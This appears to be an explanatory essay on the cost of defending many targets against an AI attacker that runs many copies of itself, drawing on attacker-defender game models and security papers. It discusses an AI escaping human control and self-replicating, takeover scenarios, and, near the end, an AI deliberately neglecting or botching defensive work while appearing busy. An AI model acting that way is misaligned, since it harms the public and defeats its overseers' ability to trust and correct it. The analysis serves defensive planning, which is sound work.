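# The cost of hardening every target against AI attackers that run many copies

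## The problem and how its price is worked out

Hardening a target means spending money to lower the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Banks, power companies and ministries do this, each against the attackers it expects. A government protecting many targets has a further problem, because an attacker who finds one site well guarded can go to another. Researchers worked on this problem intensively after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States had to divide a limited budget among very many sites.

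AI brings the problem back in a harder form. An AI system that had escaped human control could run many copies of itself, probe many targets at little cost and try again after each failure. Whether a defender can afford to harden every target, or has to stop the attacker instead, depends on how fast the cost of hardening grows as the number of attacks increases.

### The attacker and the defender's options

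A *target* is anything the attacker could damage or take over and the defender wants to protect, such as a hospital's records, the controls of a water pump or a rack of servers. Its worth depends partly on who is valuing it. In *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, Hausken (2007) added up an economic, a human and a symbolic value for each target and let every attacker have its own estimate. He priced the Statue of Liberty's copper and steel at $575,000, for example, which has little to do with why a terrorist might want to destroy it. A neglected server that its owner would hardly miss may still be worth taking for an AI attacker that needs somewhere to run another copy.

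Passwords, patches, firewalls, fences and guards all count as hardening. The defender can also prepare to limit the damage from a break-in and recover from it, with backups, spare equipment and a way to remove the intruder. *Resilience* means hardening together with these preparations. It leaves the attacker intact and able to try again. *Interdiction* means finding the attacker and disabling it, or cutting off its computing power, money or access.

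Counterterrorism researchers made much the same distinction. In *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell separated short-run efforts to detect and disrupt operations already under way from the long-run work of hardening sites. Powell argued that because hardening is slow, terrorists have time to adjust to it and will strike where the defence is weak.

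Some defences don't fit neatly on either side of this line. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025), a mathematical study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes a blockade from a delay strategy. A blockade uses enough barriers that no attacker gets through them all. In a delay strategy, every barrier may eventually fall, but each one slows the intruder and gives the defender another chance to notice and remove it. Removing an intruder from one network still counts as resilience, because the AI that sent it is presumably running somewhere else.

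An AI attacker differs from a human group mainly in that a human group runs short of people. An operation ties up the members who carry it out, so they can't attack another site at the same time, and a failure may get them arrested. Worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) and botnets (hijacked computers under a single command) have long been free of that limit. They attack on an enormous scale, but they try the same thing everywhere. Lohn observes that defences that hold against one such attempt will typically hold against all the others, so even a million more attempts add almost nothing.

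Attackers have tended to be either numerous or highly skilled, but not both. In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) contrasted militaries and operators of critical infrastructure, which might face a few highly skilled attackers, with companies that hold valuable data, which face many low-skilled ones. An AI attacker that runs many copies of itself might combine high skill with large numbers.

A *copy* is one running instance of the attacking AI, and many copies can work at the same time. An *attempt* is one try by one copy against one target. Attempts are *independent* when their chances of success do not depend on whether earlier ones failed. A worm's attempts are not independent. An AI's could be if it made each attempt different from the last, but this isn't guaranteed. Copies of one system might all overlook the same opening, in which case a thousand attempts would be only as effective as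 a much smaller number of independent ones. Copies might also share what they learn, so that every failure improves the next try.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), also by Lohn, points out that making more attempts carries a risk for the attacker too, because each one could be discovered. A discovery can help the defender trace the attacks to their source and disrupt the machinery behind them, which would stop attacks in progress and prevent later ones.

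### From layers to a price

Almost every defender relies on more than one *layer*, meaning a single defence that an attempt must get past. Most of the arithmetic of hardening, which uses seven symbols, concerns how many layers to buy.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | number of targets |
| M | total number of attempts against all targets |
| a | the attacker's cost per attempt |
| n | number of layers on a target |
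| p | chance that a layer fails |
| k | cost of one layer on one target |
| L | highest chance of any breach that the defender will accept |

An attempt succeeds only if every layer on its target fails. If the layers fail independently of one another, the chance of that is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. If the attempts are independent too, all M of them fail with chance (1 − pⁿ)^M, and the chance of at least one breach is

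1 − (1 − pⁿ)^M

This formula is from Lohn (2019), who applied it to a number of attackers (his N) facing one organisation. It also applies to many targets if they all have the same layers, because it then doesn't matter which target the attacker picks for each attempt.

The *price of hardening* is what the defender must spend on all targets to keep the chance of any breach at or below L. If a defence costs the number of layers times the price per layer, as in Lohn's 2019 paper, the price of hardening is k × n × T, where n is the smallest number of layers that meets the limit.

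Suppose each layer fails one time in ten. Five layers then let through one attempt in 100,000, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets in is about 0.001. With 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 0.01, and the defender needs a sixth layer to bring it back to 0.001. The defender has to add that layer to every target, even those that are never attacked, because nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be.

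The *exchange ratio* compares this extra spending with what the escalation cost the attacker. The sixth layer costs k on each of T targets, and the 900 additional attempts cost 900 × a. Suppose a layer costs $100 and an attempt costs $10. A defender with 50 targets pays $5,000 to cancel an escalation that cost the attacker $9,000, a ratio of about 0.6. A defender with 5,000 targets pays $500,000 to cancel the same escalation, a ratio of about 56. When the ratio is above one, each round of escalation costs the defender more than the attacker. The defender doesn't have to lose, though, because governments and large firms may be far richer than whatever is attacking them.

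The formula's simplifications bias its results in different directions. Giving every layer the same p makes a defence look weaker than it is. In Lohn's extreme case, one of two layers always fails and the other never does, so the average p is 0.5 but no attempt gets through. Treating the layers as independent makes the defence look stronger than it is, because a flaw that defeats one layer may also be present in the next. Nor is k really constant. In Lohn's 2019 paper, the price of a layer rises without limit as its failure rate approaches that of the best defence anyone can make, so no budget can buy a single perfect layer and the defender has to stack imperfect ones.

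Instead of layers, some models use a *contest function*, a formula that gives the chance of a successful attack from what each side has spent. Hausken describes a common one, the ratio form. In its simplest version, with one attacker, the chance of success is the attacker's spending on a target divided by the two sides' combined spending on it. To hold that chance to one in ten, a defender must spend nine times as much as the attacker, however much the attacker spends. The choice of formula greatly affects the defender's cost, because one extra layer offset a tenfold increase in attempts under the layer formula, whereas under the ratio form the defender would have to spend ten times as much to offset a tenfold increase in the attacker's spending.

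### An attacker that strikes once

The layer formula treats all targets as alike, but they differ. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analysed how a defender should divide scarce resources among sites when the attacker responds to the defences. The defender commits its money first, and the attacker then picks one site to strike. In the baseline case, money spent on one site protects only that site. A further setting adds border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.

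In Powell's procedure, the defender works out the expected loss at each site, which is the site's value multiplied by the chance of losing it if the attacker strikes there. The defender spends on the site with the highest expected loss until that loss falls to the level of the next site. It then spends on both, keeping their expected losses equal, until they reach the level of a third site, and continues this way until the money runs out. Sites that start below the final level get nothing.

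An attacker with one strike chooses the site where the expected loss is highest, so money spent protecting any other site doesn't reduce that loss. If the defender lowers the expected loss at the top site far below that of the next one, the attacker moves to the next site, and the extra spending is wasted. The defender therefore does best to lower the highest expected loss and, once several sites are tied for highest, to lower them all together.

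Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, showed that the solution is this tidy because the defender moves first. In Blotto games, two players divide their forces over several fronts. When both choose at the same moment, the solution often requires them to randomise in complicated ways. When the defender goes first, there is always a simple solution without randomising, and the defender's allocation is the same in every solution. Powell also covers the case where the attacker and defender value the sites differently. The defender then equalises what the attacker stands to gain across the sites, even though its own losses there may be quite unequal.

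Suppose three sites are worth 10, 6 and 3 to both the attacker and the defender. An undefended site is certain to fall if attacked, and each unit of spending on a site divides its chance of loss by e, about 2.72. If attacked, a site worth v with x units of spending therefore has an expected loss of v × e^(−x), and reducing that loss to c takes ln(v/c) units. The defender wants no site to have an expected loss above 2.

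The defender starts with the site worth 10. Lowering the expected loss there to 6 takes ln(10/6), or 0.51 units of money. Two sites now have an expected loss of 6, and lowering both to 3 takes ln 2 each, or 1.39 units in all. All three sites are then at 3, and lowering them to 2 takes ln 1.5 each, or 1.22 units in all. The total is about 3.1 units, which matches the sum for the three sites taken one at a time, ln 5 + ln 3 + ln 1.5. The first 0.51 units lower the worst loss by 4, while the last 1.22 lower it by only 1, partly because each unit has less loss left to remove and partly because the defender is by then spending on three sites at once.

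Spreading the same 3.1 units in proportion to value does a little worse. The site worth 6 would then have an expected loss of about 2.24, and the attacker would go there. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compared defence against chance with defence against an adversary, in a model where protection reduces losses linearly instead of dividing them. The best policy against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary spreads money to lower the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the proportional rule, which the paper describes as common practice.

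American practice after 2001 was in some ways cruder. Cromwell and Drozd (2008), in *Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States*, report that states shared more than a third of the federal preparedness money equally and the rest by population, regardless of each state's potential targets. Meanwhile, more operations researchers took up the idea of minimising the worst case. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, built models to guide the department's spending by minimising the maximum damage. Hunt and Zhuang (2024), in *A review of attacker-defender games*, collected 127 journal articles in the field from the preceding 15 years.

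Real defenders also have to guess what the attacker wants. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* keeps the same order of moves, with the attacker choosing the target that benefits it most given the defences, but leaves the defender unsure how much the attacker values each target. Because the defender can't be certain which target the attacker will find most attractive, it minimises its expected loss over the attacker's possible preferences. This seems the more realistic starting point for an AI system whose goals nobody has managed to determine.

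### An attacker that strikes everywhere

The assumption of a single strike was never exact, even for human groups (the September 11 attackers hijacked four aircraft). It is hard to justify for an attacker that can run as many copies as its computing power allows. So we now assume that the attacker in the example strikes all three sites.

The defence that cost 3.1 units leaves an expected loss of 2 at each site, and these losses now add up to 6, three times what the defender was prepared to accept. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) presents a similar model. The attacker divides its effort among any number of targets, and each side cares about the total damage across them. Both sides get diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of protection at a site lowers the chance of damage by less than the first did.

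When losses are summed, the defender needs to find where the next unit of money removes the most expected loss, rather than which site is worst, and to keep moving money until that reduction is the same at every site. Cromwell and Drozd proposed equal marginal expected loss across all targets as their efficiency criterion. In the example, each unit of spending removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, so equal marginal losses mean equal expected losses. A total expected loss of 2 over three sites is therefore 2/3 at each.

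| Site worth | Spending, one strike | Expected loss left | Spending, all three struck | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ln 5 = 1.61 | 2 | ln 15 = 2.71 | 2/3 |
| 6 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 2 | ln 9 = 2.20 | 2/3 |
| 3 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 | 2 | ln 4.5 = 1.50 | 2/3 |
| Total | 3.1 | 2 (the worst site) | 6.4 | 2 (the sum) |

The price has roughly doubled, from 3.1 units to 6.4. Each site needs an extra ln 3, about 1.1 units, because its share of the permitted loss is a third of what it was. The least valuable site has the largest proportional increase, with its spending nearly quadrupling.

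Something similar happens with sites that weren't on the list. A fourth site worth 1 needs no spending against a single strike, because even undefended it lies below the ceiling of 2 and the attacker would rather go elsewhere. Against an attacker that strikes everywhere, leaving it undefended uses up half of the permitted total. The cheapest solution is to bring all four sites down to 1/2 each, which costs about 8.0 units, 1.6 more than with three sites. Of that increase, 0.7 goes to the new site and the rest to tightening the other three to make room for it.

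One extra site adds modestly to the price of defense, but many small ones can add a lot. Suppose a hundred sites worth 0.1 each replace the fourth site. A defender facing a single strike would spend nothing on them, because a human group that could mount only one attack would ignore them. An attacker with enough copies can strike them all, which puts a combined value of 10 at risk, as much as the largest site. The price of holding the total expected loss to 2 then rises to about 181 units, of which about 164 go to the hundred small sites.

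That figure assumes that a unit of spending has the same effect at a tiny site as at a large one, which could easily be wrong because real targets differ. Hausken gives each target its own unit costs of defence and attack, and contrasts the gold at Fort Knox, which is very hard to attack, with an underground railway, which is spread out and so costly to defend and cheap to attack. Small targets might be cheap to harden. They might also run the same software, in which case a *shared repair*, a fix that someone develops once and every owner can install, would replace a hundred separate purchases.

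So far each site has faced one attempt. If copies can keep trying, the chance of losing a site grows with each attempt. If each of the original three sites faces ten independent attempts, thirty in all, the defender needs about 13 units to hold the total to 2, compared with 6.4 for a single attempt at each. The sites and their values are the same, so the increase comes entirely from M.

An attacker may also change its effort when the defences change. In Zhuang and Bier's model, more protection can lead the attacker to give up, because attacking is less rewarding, or to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success. The model assumes that further effort becomes more burdensome as total effort grows, because additional resources for attack are increasingly hard to obtain. That fits an attacker who has to recruit people and buy explosives. But an AI that starts another copy on a machine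 it has already taken over may find the next attempt no more burdensome than the last. In that case trying harder seems the more likely response, though neither computing power nor access to it is free.

The price of hardening is a minor worry for a defender of three sites but a serious one for a country, whose T includes every hospital, pumping station and office network that an AI might find useful, and whose M could run into the millions. The price, k × n × T, rises in direct proportion to T, but it depends on M only through n, the number of layers each target needs. People who think hardening stays affordable expect n to rise slowly even if M grows very large. Others expect the defender's cost, which must be paid for every target, to outgrow the attacker's cost of a × M as attempts get cheaper. A third view is that the money would do more good if it were spent on finding the attacker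 and shutting it down. All three views depend on how fast the price of hardening rises as M and T grow.

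## The view that hardening stays affordable

People who think hardening stays affordable can accept that AI copies will make enormous numbers of attempts, because in the layer model a thousandfold increase in attempts requires only a handful of extra layers per target. A second argument is that any system has a limited number of weaknesses, so a defender who keeps looking will eventually find and fix them all. Some would also tolerate an occasional breach, since a defender who recovers quickly can survive one.

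### Why layers keep up with attempts

In the earlier example, a sixth layer offset a tenfold increase in attempts because each extra layer multiplies the attacker's difficulty, while each extra attempt only adds to its chances.

Lohn applied this reasoning to AI attackers in the 2025 study that distinguishes blockade from delay, a second version of which appeared in May 2026. The blockade model starts from the chance of at least one breach, 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^M. When that chance is small, it is close to M × pⁿ, the number of attempts times the chance that any one of them succeeds. Setting M × pⁿ equal to the permitted chance L and solving for n gives the number of layers each target needs:

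n ≈ ln(M/L) / ln(1/p)

The number of attempts, M, appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of layers a defender needs grows very slowly as attempts increase. Lohn's example uses weak layers that fail 43% of the time and allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of any breach. The defender needs about 10 layers against five attempts, 27 against five million, and 35 against five billion. Each thousandfold increase in attempts requires roughly eight more layers.

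The defender can also improve its existing layers. Ten layers would hold off the five million attempts if each failed 11% of the time instead of 43%. Lohn suggests that AI could help by sifting through false alarms, which would let the defender set its alarms to be more sensitive. Improving existing layers may also disrupt work less than adding new ones, since each layer can slow down the people who work behind it.

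Which of the two is cheaper depends on how the price of a layer rises with its quality. In the price curve from Lohn's 2019 paper, a layer costs a fixed amount divided by the gap between its failure rate and that of the best layer anyone can make. Combining that curve with the formula for n shows that total cost is lowest when the layers are surprisingly weak, failing about 37% of the time if the best possible layer is nearly perfect and about 46% of the time if the best possible layer fails one time in ten. These rates don't depend on M, so a defender facing more attempts should buy more layers of the same quality. That supports treating k and p as constants while attacks grow. However, Lohn chose the curve for its general shape and did not fit it to real prices.

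A company network can have many layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, intrusion detection and restricted permissions. If each layer failed only one time in ten, the network would need about ten layers against five million attempts, rather than twenty-seven. Lohn acknowledges that some targets have fewer layers. An exposed web service may have little more than a firewall and a check on what users type in. With only two layers, each would have to fail no more than about once in 70,000 attempts to give the same protection, which is much harder to achieve than adding a few mediocre products.

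The formula also assumes that layers fail independently and that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. Critics of this view dispute both assumptions. Lohn offers the models as a starting point for debate about scale and does not claim they settle whether AI favours attack or defence.

### Layers that buy time

A blockade works only if at least one layer holds against every attempt. In Lohn's delay model, success instead depends on the defender noticing the intruder in time.

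Suppose an intruder needs a time τ to get past each layer, and the defender detects intruders at a constant rate λ. The chance that the intruder gets past one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ), and the chance that it gets past all n is e^(−λτn). This has the same form as pⁿ, so the number of layers needed is again logarithmic in the number of attempts:

n ≈ ln(M/L) / (λτ)

If the defender takes as long on average to spot an intruder as the intruder takes to break a layer (λτ = 1), the defender needs about 21 layers to hold the chance of any breach to one in a thousand against a million attempts, and about 35 against a trillion. This version assumes that intruders cover their tracks perfectly, so the defender can catch them only at the layer they are currently attacking. Intruders who left traces would be easier to catch.

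The defender can detect intruders faster (λ), slow them down (τ) or add layers (n). Because λ, τ and n are multiplied together, doubling any one of them has the same effect on the chance of a breach. Lohn recommends raising all three together, since increasing one raises the product more when the others are large.

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders by the same factor, the product λτ stays the same, but each attacker can make more attempts in a given period. Lohn finds that the extra attempts matter little. At λτ = 1, the defender needs only about 14 more layers if both sides become a million times faster.

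A change in relative speed is much more serious. If attackers become ten times faster and detection doesn't improve, λτ falls to 0.1, and the 21 layers needed against a million attempts become about 207. Lohn gives some reasons to doubt that attackers would gain so much. Network scans are already automatic, phishing attackers have to wait for someone to open the message, the network limits how fast stolen files can be transferred, and encrypting a hard drive takes an AI as long as it takes a human. Attackers also often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can slow attacks further by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfer speeds or locking accounts after failed logins. These points are plausible for many attacks, but they concern the steps that are already fast. An attacker might still save a lot of time on the planning between those steps.

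The delay model is much less encouraging in one version from Lohn's 2019 paper, in which the defender can also find and repair broken layers while the attack continues. If one attacker breaks a layer every day and the defender takes ten days to find and repair each one, the number of broken layers climbs to ten and stays there, because repairs then keep pace with the damage, so eleven layers are enough. But a hundred such attackers break a hundred layers a day, and the number of broken layers climbs towards a thousand. The number of layers needed therefore rises in proportion to the number of attackers, and Lohn calls this "whack-a-mole" strategy untenable for organisations that face many threats.

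The two versions differ in whether attackers benefit from each other's work. Each attacker has to get through all the layers on its own in the logarithmic version, but in the whack-a-mole version, the layers that different attackers break add up. So the defender can delay many copies affordably only by keeping one copy's progress from helping the others.

### The price for many targets

With the blockade model's number of layers in place of n, the price of hardening all T targets, k × n × T, becomes

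T × k × ln(M/L) / ln(1/p)

When attempts double, the logarithm grows by ln 2, whatever M was before. The defender therefore pays the same amount, T × k × ln 2 / ln(1/p), to offset each doubling. Each doubling costs the attacker a × M, which is twice as much as the one before. So if an attempt costs anything at all, there is some number of attempts beyond which each further doubling costs the attacker more than it costs the defender.

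Suppose a layer costs $10,000 per target, an attempt costs $10 and a layer fails 43% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate the formula, and real costs could be very different. Offsetting a doubling in the number of attempts then costs the defender about $8,200 per target on average. Because the defender can't buy part of a layer, in practice it pays $10,000 for most doublings and nothing for a few.

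| Attempts per target before doubling | Defender's extra cost per target | Attacker's extra cost per target | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $8,200 | $100 | 82 |
| 100 | $8,200 | $1,000 | 8.2 |
| 820 | $8,200 | $8,200 | 1 |
| 10,000 | $8,200 | $100,000 | 0.08 |

Each doubling of attempts hurts the defender more than the attacker until there are about 820 attempts per target, after which it hurts the attacker more, and increasingly so. The exchange ratio is therefore bad for the defender in small attacks, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry. The example in the previous section, where 5,000 targets gave a ratio of 56, was a small attack in this sense, because it had only 1,000 attempts and most targets faced none.

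The exchange ratio compares costs only for the next doubling, but the defender also has to pay for all the earlier layers. With 1,000 targets, the ratio first favours the defender at 820 attempts per target. Each target then needs about 24 layers, which brings the defender's total bill to about $243 million, while the attacker has spent $8.2 million. The attacker's total doesn't catch up until about 28,500 attempts per target. A wealthy country might find $243 million quite affordable, but it would be spending about 30 times as much as its attacker.

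The turning point also depends on the price of an attempt. If an attempt costs ten cents instead of $10, the turning point rises from about 820 attempts per target to about 82,000. The number of targets does not change the turning point, measured in attempts per target, but it does change the total. With ten times as many targets, each facing the same number of attempts, defenders have ten times as many places to protect and need about 2.7 more layers on each, because the one permitted breach could happen in more places.

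### When both sides spend more

So far the attacker has escalated and the defender has responded, but AI would probably raise both sides' capabilities at once, since the tools that find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined how the chances of attack change when investment on both sides grows together, and concluded that growth often favours the attacker first and the defender later.

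One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. An attacker acquires a zero day when it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose the defender's systems contain V flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, with each side's discoveries unrelated to the other's. The defender has missed a fraction (V − D)/V of all flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold

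A × (V − D)/V

usable ones. With ten flaws and one discovery each, the attacker expects to hold 0.9 of a zero day, because the two sides have most likely found different flaws. With five discoveries each, it expects 2.5, the most it can get while the two sides are evenly matched. With eight each, the figure is back down to 1.6, and when both sides find all ten it is zero.

An attacker that outspends the defender can delay this result but not prevent it. If the attacker finds flaws at twice the defender's rate, it will hold five zero days on average when the defender has found half the flaws, but none once the defender has found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around a wall that covers only half the border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value.

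*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, attributes the result to two features of software. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, so the attacker has the advantage while both sides know little. But a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so the defender gains the advantage once it has found nearly all of them.

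The model does not establish where real software falls on this curve. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argued that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too, so each discovery does little to reduce the attacker's stock. Their model gives the same result when investment is low. They also assume that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, although real developers do so all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favour defenders decisively only if those tools can find large majorities of the flaws in a system faster than new ones appear. It could also help defenders if both sides' tools work alike and find mostly the same flaws, because fewer of the attacker's discoveries would remain usable.

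Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the balance may be shifting towards defenders, especially in software security, based on measures of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The evidence is tentative, partly because few measures cover cyberspace as a whole, and even those are rarely tracked over time.

Growth doesn't favour the defender in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together produce the pattern:

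- the defender wins at any point it fully covers
- with enough investment, it can fully cover every point
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps
- overall success for the attacker depends on success at one or more points

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor hits its missile half the time and the defender fires two at each, 25 missiles out of 100 get through. If both sides double their arsenals, 50 get through. To change this, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, and the interceptors would get in each other's way. A swarm of defensive drones might come closer, because drones can coordinate, hover in place and take on several attackers one after another.

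Lohn's result is so favourable to the defender partly because a firewall can block many attempts, whereas a missile interceptor is used up on one missile and the defender has to buy more for every missile that arrives. If a defence does consume something with each attempt, such as the time of an analyst who must look into every alert, its cost grows with M and the total cost no longer grows only logarithmically.

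### Finding and repairing every weakness

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows that a defender who finds everything is safe, but it doesn't show how long that would take. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) answer that question in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* for systems built around a language model, such as an assistant that reads documents and uses tools. The *attack surface* of such a system, meaning all the ways it can be attacked, includes the wording of prompts, earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tools.

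In their model, testing and repair proceed in rounds. They make three assumptions:

- In every round, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance ε of being discovered.
- The defender repairs every attack it discovers before the next round.
- Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

If the attack surface is finite, the defender then eventually covers all of it with probability 1. Each attack has at most a 1 − ε chance of surviving one round, and at most a (1 − ε)^t chance of surviving t rounds. With V attacks on the surface, the chance that any survive t rounds is at most V(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

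The same bound implies that the defender needs at most about ln(V/δ)/ε rounds to find and fix every possible attack with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million possible attacks, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, about 2,070 rounds are enough to be 99.9% sure of having fixed them all. Ten million attacks would take only about 230 more rounds, because the bound is again logarithmic, this time in the size of the attack surface. But the bound is also inversely proportional to ε, which is set by the attack that is hardest to find. If that attack has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of discovery per round, the bound rises to about 207,000 rounds.

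This can go much faster when each repair covers a whole family of related attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who picks one attack at random in each round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate repair for each, covering them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the same attacks fall into ten families of 100, and one repair covers a family, the average falls to about 29 rounds. If repairs sometimes fail, the process takes longer but still finishes, provided that failed repairs don't damage earlier ones.

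The third assumption is harder to meet than it sounds. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training of a language model disrupted its earlier safety training. They therefore recommend that defenders keep a growing collection of past attacks and test every update against all of them, along with harmless cases so that a defence can't pass by blocking everything. The first assumption is also difficult, because some attacks are discovered only when somebody uses them, and the theorem doesn't cover the harm from that first use.

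The guarantee also weakens when the attack surface keeps growing. Each new capability can allow new attacks, as when a model starts accepting longer inputs and attacks that were previously too long become possible. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will still eventually cover any particular attack that remains discoverable, but at every moment there may be another it hasn't covered yet. An attacker with many copies could keep searching for that one, so the defence depends on how fast the defender covers the surface relative to how fast the surface grows.

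### Spending on recovery

If some weakness is always open, the defender also has to think about what happens after a breach. Majumdar and Chavan compare spending on discovery, which finds weaknesses before the attacker does, with spending on repair, which shortens the time an attacker can exploit one. As in Powell's models, the defender commits its money first and the attacker responds. The attacker's gain and the defender's loss are both proportional to how long a breach lasts.

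The attacker gives up altogether once the product of the discovery rate and the repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold is the value of a breach to the attacker per unit of time, multiplied by the attacker's search productivity and divided by the cost of its effort. If that effort becomes ten times cheaper, the threshold rises tenfold. The defender can reach the threshold by increasing either rate, so faster repair can deter an attack even though repair happens only after a breach.

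However, deterrence may cost more than it is worth. In Majumdar and Chavan's numerical example, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1. When the attacker's effort costs only 0.125 per unit, the defender does best to spend nothing extra on discovery and raise the repair rate to 2.40. This leaves an expected 0.30 units of time under compromise and a total cost of 4.10, including losses. If the defender could invest only in discovery, those figures would be 0.79 and 6.57. When the attacker's effort costs 0.25 per unit, the defender should fund both. The chance of a breach is then 58% whether or not the defender can buy faster repair, but breaches are much shorter when it can. Once the attacker's effort costs 0.6 per unit, the defender does best to deter the attacker completely.

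These figures are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan didn't calibrate them to real attacks. Still, the result bears directly on AI attackers, whose effort might cost very little. It suggests that a defender facing such attackers should spend its money on recovery and accept being breached. In the case where effort costs the least, the formulas imply that the attacker succeeds about 73% of the time.

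Whether that is tolerable depends on what a breach does. The model fits an office network well, because an hour of downtime does much less harm than a day. It fits badly when most of the harm comes at once, as when an intruder copies secret files or damages a machine that takes a year to replace. An AI that needs only a few minutes on a server to start another copy elsewhere might also succeed before any repair could begin. Backups and quick repairs keep resilience affordable for targets like the office network, but targets where most of the harm comes at once still need hardening to a very low L.

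### The policy case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for resilience as a general approach to AI risk in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They are sceptical of policies that try to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands, partly because such policies would concentrate the technology in a few firms and so create single points of failure. They prefer to strengthen defences downstream of AI models, such as email filters, which can catch phishing messages whichever model wrote them.

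Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related case in July 2025 in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with their builders' goals) take over the world. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, quotes and answers the main passages in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). Buterin wants defenders to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that hunting down every threat seems to require one dominant power that watches everybody, which isn't workable in a world of rival states. A powerful AI could also take over the surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. Hardened targets carry less of that risk because there is no single system to capture.

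Buterin also argues that the technology that makes the attacker dangerous should make protection cheaper. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest could surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings to protect against engineered diseases. He therefore expects k in the price formula to fall as attackers improve. He also sees value in defenses that fall well short of a clean victory for humans, much as Majumdar and Chavan's defender accepts breaches and works to shorten them.

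Kokotajlo agrees that hardening targets is preferable where it is feasible, but doubts that it is always feasible. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour that would stop every attack. He also thinks that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Tom Davidson replies that a six-month delay is acceptable, because a takeover that depended on building physical infrastructure would take years.

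Abram Demski objects that in the scenario the best AIs are all on the same side, and humans would depend on them to develop the defences. The AIs could fail to produce any defence that threatened their plans, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggests having human experts draw up their own list of the most promising defences and compare it with the AI's. If the AI kept missing good ideas, people would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo expects that the AI could get away with it by working conspicuously on many defensive projects and neglecting the few that mattered, while the humans argued over whether this was sinister. He accepts that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare effective countermeasures to any particular line of attack, but doubts whether such a rival would exist, and be close enough behind, when the defender needed it.

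## The view that the cost of hardening outruns the cost of attack

The cost of hardening grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts only if each new layer multiplies the attacker's difficulty, the layers fail independently, and attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the cost may rise in proportion to the number of attempts, or the defender may be unable to reach the desired level of safety at any cost. Attackers may also adapt to a defence after the defender has paid for it, making it less valuable.

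### Money that buys less and less

In the layer model, the tenth $10,000 spent on a target cuts the attacker's chance by the same factor as the first. Spending might be much less effective than that. Suppose an attempt succeeds with chance 1/(1 + κd), where d is the defender's spending on each target and κ measures how effective that spending is. This is the ratio-form contest function from the first section, with the attacker's effort per attempt held fixed. Each further halving of the attacker's chance then costs twice as much as the one before.

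With M attempts, the expected number of breaches is M/(1 + κd), so holding the chance of any breach to a small L requires

d ≈ M/(κL)

Hardening all T targets costs T × M/(κL), which rises in proportion to the number of attempts, M. Each additional attempt costs the attacker a and the defender T/(κL), so the exchange ratio is T/(κLa) regardless of the size of the attack. Unlike under the logarithmic formula, the ratio never turns in the defender's favour as attempts increase.

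In an invented example, the first $10,000 spent on hardening halves the attacker's chance of success, and the defender wants at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of any breach. The table gives the cost of protecting one target.

| Attempts | One defence | Two layers | Ten layers | As many $10,000 layers as needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | $2 million | $151,000 | $140,000 |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $20 million | $298,000 | $200,000 |
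| 100,000 | $1 trillion | $200 million | $531,000 | $270,000 |

A defender can respond by dividing its spending among several defences instead of putting it all into one, as the middle columns show. If n layers each follow the ratio form and the attacker's chances of getting past them multiply, the cost per target is (n/κ) × ((M/L)^(1/n) − 1). This grows roughly with the square root of M for two layers and the tenth root for ten. Cost that rises in proportion to M is therefore a real danger for a target with only one or two distinct defences, such as an exposed web service, but much less of one for a company network with ten.

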